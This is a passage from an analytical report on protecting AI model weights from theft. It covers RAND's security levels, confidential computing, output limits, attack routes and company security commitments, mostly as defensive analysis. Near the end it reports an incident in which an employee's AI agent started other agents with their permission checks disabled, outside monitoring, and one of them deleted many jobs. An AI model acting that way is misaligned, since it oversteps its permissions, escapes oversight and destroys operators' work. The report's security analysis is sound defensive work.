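SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to have access. The developer in the earlier example could therefore reach SL2 even though 32 of its employees could each take the weights alone.

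SL3 adds insiders, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. It doesn't ask for stronger encryption of stored weights. Instead, nobody may read a copy of the weights directly, including people who are authorised to work with them. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

- They can use functions that the security team has approved, such as one that runs the model and returns only its output. The team has to review these functions carefully. One that reads a single weight looks harmless, but someone could run it until they had every weight.
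- They can run any code they like on a server that returns very little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year in total.
- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND would let at most 100 people use the output-limited server, 50 use the isolated network and 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

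The suggested limits for the server don't fit the example model well. RAND proposes letting each researcher receive 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take the four-bit version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in ten months. Together, the accounts may receive 600 GB a year, which is 30 times the 1% limit of 20 GB for a 2 TB model. A developer would therefore have to enforce the total limit as well as the individual quotas.

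### RAND's conditions for confidential computing

SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state-sponsored hackers, the kind that top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year. At this level RAND first asks for encryption that protects weights in use. It recommends confidential computing and sets three conditions for the protected area in which the model runs:

1. The hardware protects the area against physical attacks.
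2. The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the protected area and never leaves it.
3. The area runs only signed code that the developer has audited in advance, and that code returns nothing except the model's response.

When RAND wrote this in 2024, accelerators didn't meet the first condition. The TEE.fail attack has since shown that Intel's and AMD's server processors don't meet it either.

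The second condition is stricter than the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in which a KMS outside the protected area holds the key. Running the KMS in its own protected area would come closer to meeting RAND's condition, but the developer would then need another copy of the weights, encrypted with a different key, in case it lost the first key.

The third condition is realistic for a finished model but hard to meet during training. A developer that turns on confidential computing today gains a useful defence against remote intruders but does not meet everything RAND asks for at SL4. RAND included confidential computing, even though it is immature, because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

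### Limiting how much data can leave

SL4 also calls for an output-rate limit enforced in hardware, for instance with cables that can carry only a little data. RAND suggests limiting the combined output of all connections from the systems holding the weights to about 5% of the weights' size per year. This limit still works after an intruder has obtained the plaintext weights. It doesn't depend on inspecting the traffic, so encrypting the stolen file before sending it doesn't get around the limit.

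If a thief needs a fraction *f* of the model's full size, and the limit lets a fraction *c* out each year, the theft takes

$$t = \frac{f}{c} \text{ years}$$

For the 2 TB model, a 5% limit allows 100 GB a year.

| What the thief needs | Amount of data | Time at 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 TB | 20 years |
| The four-bit version | 0.5 TB | 5 years |
| A tenth of the full size | 0.2 TB | 2 years |

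Developers should plan for the last row. RAND advises them to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less. Rounding the weights to four bits already cuts the size to a quarter. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token, so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a quarter of the weights. A quarter of the four-bit version is 125 GB, which would take 15 months to send. The developer can compensate by setting the yearly limit at 5% of a tenth of the model's size, or 10 GB. At that rate, sending even a tenth of the model would take 20 years.

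A limit of 100 GB a year would also restrict how many customers can be served at once. It averages about 3.2 KB per second, or roughly 800 tokens per second at four characters per token. If each customer receives 50 tokens per second, that is enough for 16 customers. Compressing the text would raise that number several times over, but not nearly enough for a popular chatbot.

RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the model. If each had its own output allowance, the developer could serve more customers, but an intruder who controlled 20 setups could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. The experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them very useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A research cluster that returns charts and short summaries can easily stay within the limit, but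 the developer of a public service has to choose between a loose limit and very little capacity.

An output limit also does little against distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they measurably improve the imitation on high-risk tasks. At 10,000 tokens per transcript, the whole set would be about 400 MB, which an attacker could extract in a day and a half under a limit of 100 GB a year.

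### Removing the host at SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. For that level, it recommends keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Data should rarely leave that network, and only with the approval of several people. It should be encrypted and carried on easily destroyed media such as optical discs, each able to hold at most 1% of the weights.

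RAND also caps the total at 50 GB a month, with an exception for transferring the weights. This cap is loose for the example model, since it allows 600 GB a year, which is more than the whole four-bit version. A model would have to be 12 TB for 600 GB to be 5% of it. With a smaller model, the developer would rely mainly on the people who approve each transfer.

A production model can't be this isolated, because it has to answer customers. RAND recommends developing a device for AI models similar to a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant box that uses keys without revealing them. With it, outsiders could get answers from the model but not its weights. SL5 also forbids backup ways of recovering a key, including an emergency account that can override everything. If the developer loses a key, it also loses the copy of the weights encrypted with that key.

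Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard builds on RAND's SL5, describe the attacker in more detail, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. In their architecture, only the accelerator decrypts the weights, and it re-encrypts any data before the host can access it, so the host's memory doesn't hold plaintext. The accelerator's cores and memory still do during computation, so the draft calls for protecting them against tampering.

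Current accelerators can't do all this. The draft points to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that doesn't require trusting the main processor and attests the sequence of tasks that the accelerator runs. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They warn that new hardware features take years, so a developer has to approach chipmakers long before it needs the features.

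Their network has no outside connections, which suits a developer that uses a model internally. They expect the most capable models to provide more value by automating AI research than by serving customers. They don't show how to run a public service at the same security level.

### Nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories, and scores how feasible each is for different attackers. Those scores can't show how much encryption contributes, because RAND generally assumed a victim at SL1, which already encrypts its weights. The table instead applies the lessons of the incidents to RAND's categories. It assumes client-side encryption and compute hosts without confidential computing.

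| RAND's category | An attack that encryption stops | An attack that it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised physical access | Stealing a drive without its key | Copying memory from a running server |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Tapping an encrypted cable | Reading secrets from a running chip's radio emissions |
| Compromising existing credentials | Stealing a login that can read files but can't use the key | Stealing the login of a researcher with a decryption right |
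| Undermining the access control system | Defeating the storage service's permissions | Taking over both the KMS and the storage service |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a forgotten copy that is encrypted | Finding a forgotten copy in plaintext |
| Human intelligence | Bribing a storage administrator | Bribing an engineer who deploys code to hosts |
| Supply-chain attacks | Corrupting a backup supplier that handles only ciphertext | Corrupting software that runs on the hosts |
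| Running unauthorised code | Planting malware on a backup server | Planting malware on a compute host |
| AI-specific attacks | None | Exploiting a flaw in the serving software, or distilling the model |

Encryption hinders eight of the nine attack categories but doesn't fully stop any of them. It hinders those eight because an attacker who reaches only ciphertext must also obtain a key or permission to decrypt. It doesn't affect the ninth category, AI-specific attacks, because they go through machines that already use the weights in plaintext.

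Encryption doesn't hinder all eight equally. It blocks most thefts of storage drives but only a small part of the supply-chain attacks, because attackers who corrupt software will usually aim for the hosts where the weights are decrypted. RAND's categories describe how an attacker gets in, while the value of encryption depends on what the attacker can reach afterwards. Malware on a backup server and malware on a compute host belong to the same category, but encryption protects the weights only against the first. Any credit for encryption therefore has to be more specific than "protects against unauthorised code" or "protects against stolen credentials".

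### Is encryption an independent layer?

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each must stay secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined", because RAND expects attackers to know of flaws or have access that the developer doesn't know about. The developer's testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND considers the whole system's security to have failed.

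Suppose a developer counts disk encryption, server-side encryption, TLS, the KMS policy and a login check as five layers. A thief who steals the login of a researcher allowed to read and decrypt the model can get through all five, even though each works as designed. The login check accepts the stolen login, the KMS policy allows the request, the drives and the storage service decrypt the file, and TLS protects it on its way to the thief.

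Encryption can't count as an independent layer against an attacker who has permission to decrypt the weights. Encryption and the key management system (KMS) that grants that permission count as one layer, because an attacker who has fully compromised the KMS can have the weights decrypted. Encrypting the file again under a key in the same KMS wouldn't add a second layer.

The output limit would work against the thief with the researcher's login, whom encryption wouldn't stop, provided that the weights were readable only on machines behind the limit. If a technician carried out a drive, the limit wouldn't help, but encryption would keep the weights on it unreadable.

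RAND doesn't specify whether a layer has to work against every attack or only some. If it has to work against all of them, hardly any measure qualifies. Counting the layers on each attack route separately is more practical. If someone tries to carry a drive out of the building, encryption and the guards could count as two layers. If the attack goes through a compute host, ordinary encryption would not count as a layer, so the developer would need other layers, such as a restricted interface and an output limit.

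### Encryption as an entry requirement

A grading scheme can credit encryption in at least three ways. The simplest is to require developers to encrypt their weights to pass, but give them no further credit for it. RAND's lists come close to this for stored weights. Assessors can check the requirement easily, and a developer can't use stronger ciphers to make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

But an assessor can learn very little from a pass about how well the encryption protects the weights. A developer whose storage service decrypts the model for 40 roles would pass, and so would one that encrypts the file itself and lets five roles decrypt it. An entry requirement also gives the first developer no reason to improve.

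### Credit for each route

An assessor could instead estimate the chance of theft along each route and lower the estimate only for routes where encryption helps. This fits RAND's warning that spending more on defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another.

If route *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of leading to a theft in a given year, and the routes are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

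$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

The probabilities below are invented for illustration. In the second column, the developer has encrypted its drives, backups and links properly and kept the keys elsewhere.

| Route | Chance of theft before | Chance of theft after |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen drive | 1% | 0.1% |
| Stolen backup | 3% | 0.1% |
| Tapped link | 2% | 0.1% |
| Compromised compute host | 10% | 10% |
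| Privileged insider | 5% | 5% |
| **At least one theft** | **19.5%** | **14.8%** |

Better encryption removes about 95% of the risk on the three routes it affects (drives, backups and links), but only a quarter of the total risk. Making those routes perfectly safe would lower the total only from 14.8% to 14.5%. Halving the risk to compute hosts instead would lower it to 10.0%, about as large a reduction as all the encryption achieved.

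These results depend on the invented numbers. A developer with well-isolated hosts and careless movers would gain much more from encrypting its drives. Under this method, the assessor must still say which routes encryption affects, and a good result on drives can't hide a bad one on hosts. But nobody has reliable probabilities for these thefts, so two assessors could reach very different totals for the same company.

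### When thieves change route

The calculation assumes that blocking one route leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for someone who happens to buy an old drive in an online auction and would never break into a data centre, but not for an intelligence service that wants a particular model and can try another route.

Suppose encryption leads some attackers who would have targeted drives, backups and links to target hosts and insiders instead. If this raises the risk to hosts from 10% to 12% and the risk from insiders from 5% to 6%, the total risk after encryption is 17.5% instead of 14.8%. Encryption then reduces the total by 2 percentage points instead of 4.8. If the risk to hosts rose to 15%, with the insider risk still at 5%, the reduction would disappear. An attacker who makes only one attempt, by the most promising route, would have chosen the host even without encryption, so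 encryption would leave that attacker's 10% chance unchanged.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. By the same reasoning, encrypting stored weights makes the decrypted copies in memory a more attractive target.

This is also an argument for encryption, because attackers who can choose their route will use the easiest one. If the developer kept plaintext backups with several suppliers, a determined thief might have a 30% chance of getting one and would ignore the hosts. Encrypting the backups would force the thief back to the hosts, where the chance is 10%. That is a much larger gain than the calculation that treats the routes as independent gives. Attacking the hosts is probably also riskier for the thief, because an intruder on a live server may set off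 an alarm, while someone who buys a lost drive can try to read it at home.

### Counting who can get plaintext

A third way is to give credit for how few people and machines can obtain the plaintext. In the earlier example, encrypting the stored weights cut the number of people who could steal them without help from 74 to 32, and separating duties cut it to seven. An assessor using an entry requirement would not have counted the second reduction, because separating duties doesn't change how the files are encrypted.

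Designs that a developer could describe as "encrypted at rest and in transit" can differ in how many machines, and which parts of them, handle the weights in plaintext. Suppose the storage service runs on 200 servers and the model runs on four compute hosts. Up to 204 machines handle plaintext with server-side encryption, but only the four hosts do with client-side encryption. In the architecture that Thiergart and colleagues propose, the weights would be readable only inside the hosts' accelerators.

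This count also shows why encryption still matters against attackers who switch to another route. The example developer has 60 copies of its checkpoints, spread over many drives, and can't put an alarm and a guard on every one. If the copies are encrypted, it can concentrate its protection on four hosts, the KMS and the people who can use or change them. An output limit also depends on encrypting every copy, because a thief could copy a single plaintext backup outside the limited network at full speed. RAND similarly warns about extra, less secure copies of the weights.

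Concentrating the defence makes the KMS a more valuable target, so the developer has to protect it at least as well as the hosts.

A count alone can mislead, because one host that takes requests from the internet may be more dangerous than ten on an isolated network. An assessor would also need to know where the machines are and what each person can do. The count should include people who can give themselves access, such as anyone who can edit the KMS policy without someone else's approval. It should also include AI agents that act with an employee's permissions, which wouldn't appear on a list of human employees. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee's agent, on a cluster with very sensitive resources, started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of these agents, and the company found out only because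 one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The account doesn't suggest that the agents touched any weights.

The three methods work best together. Encryption at rest and in transit should be required at SL1 and SL2, roughly as it is now. From SL3 upwards, a developer should earn credit for encryption only by showing that it reduces the number of people and machines that can access plaintext. Estimates for each route can help the developer decide what to fix next, but they are too uncertain to determine a grade.

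### What the companies commit to

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a useful test, because it lists the controls that the company uses to protect its weights. ai.rud.is counts ten:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of the only programs allowed to run
- hardware security keys for logging in
- authorisation of each device
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
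- hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts
- separation of the network into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- refusal of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Encryption isn't among the ten controls Anthropic lists. Anthropic almost certainly encrypts its weights, and may have left this out because everyone expects it. Most of the ten controls restrict who can reach the weights, what can run near them or how fast data can leave, so a grade that relied heavily on encryption would miss nearly all of them.

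The list isn't detailed enough to grade the company. It doesn't give the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't work out whether copying a model would take days or decades. Anthropic also blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but readers can't tell which controls have gaps.

The ten controls span several RAND levels. Hardware security keys appear at SL2, approval by two people at SL3, and strict lists of allowed programs at SL4. Anthropic designed its protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, but RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including disgruntled employees. Anthropic could therefore have some SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3.

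The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used its own grades, High and Critical. Outsiders can learn from such grades how serious an attacker the company is preparing for, but not how many people and machines can access the decrypted weights.

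In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. These accounts don't explain which of RAND's measures the companies lacked or how the reviewers weighed them.

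Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that governments should require it.

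The rating is plausible, given what Anthropic excludes, but it rests on unpublished reviews. If it is right, stronger encryption of stored weights is probably not what either company needs, because RAND adds no requirements for it above SL2. This fits Rosen's recommendations to the companies, which Mehta lists as isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Rosen acknowledged that these changes could slow the companies' work on new models, a much greater burden than encrypting a drive.
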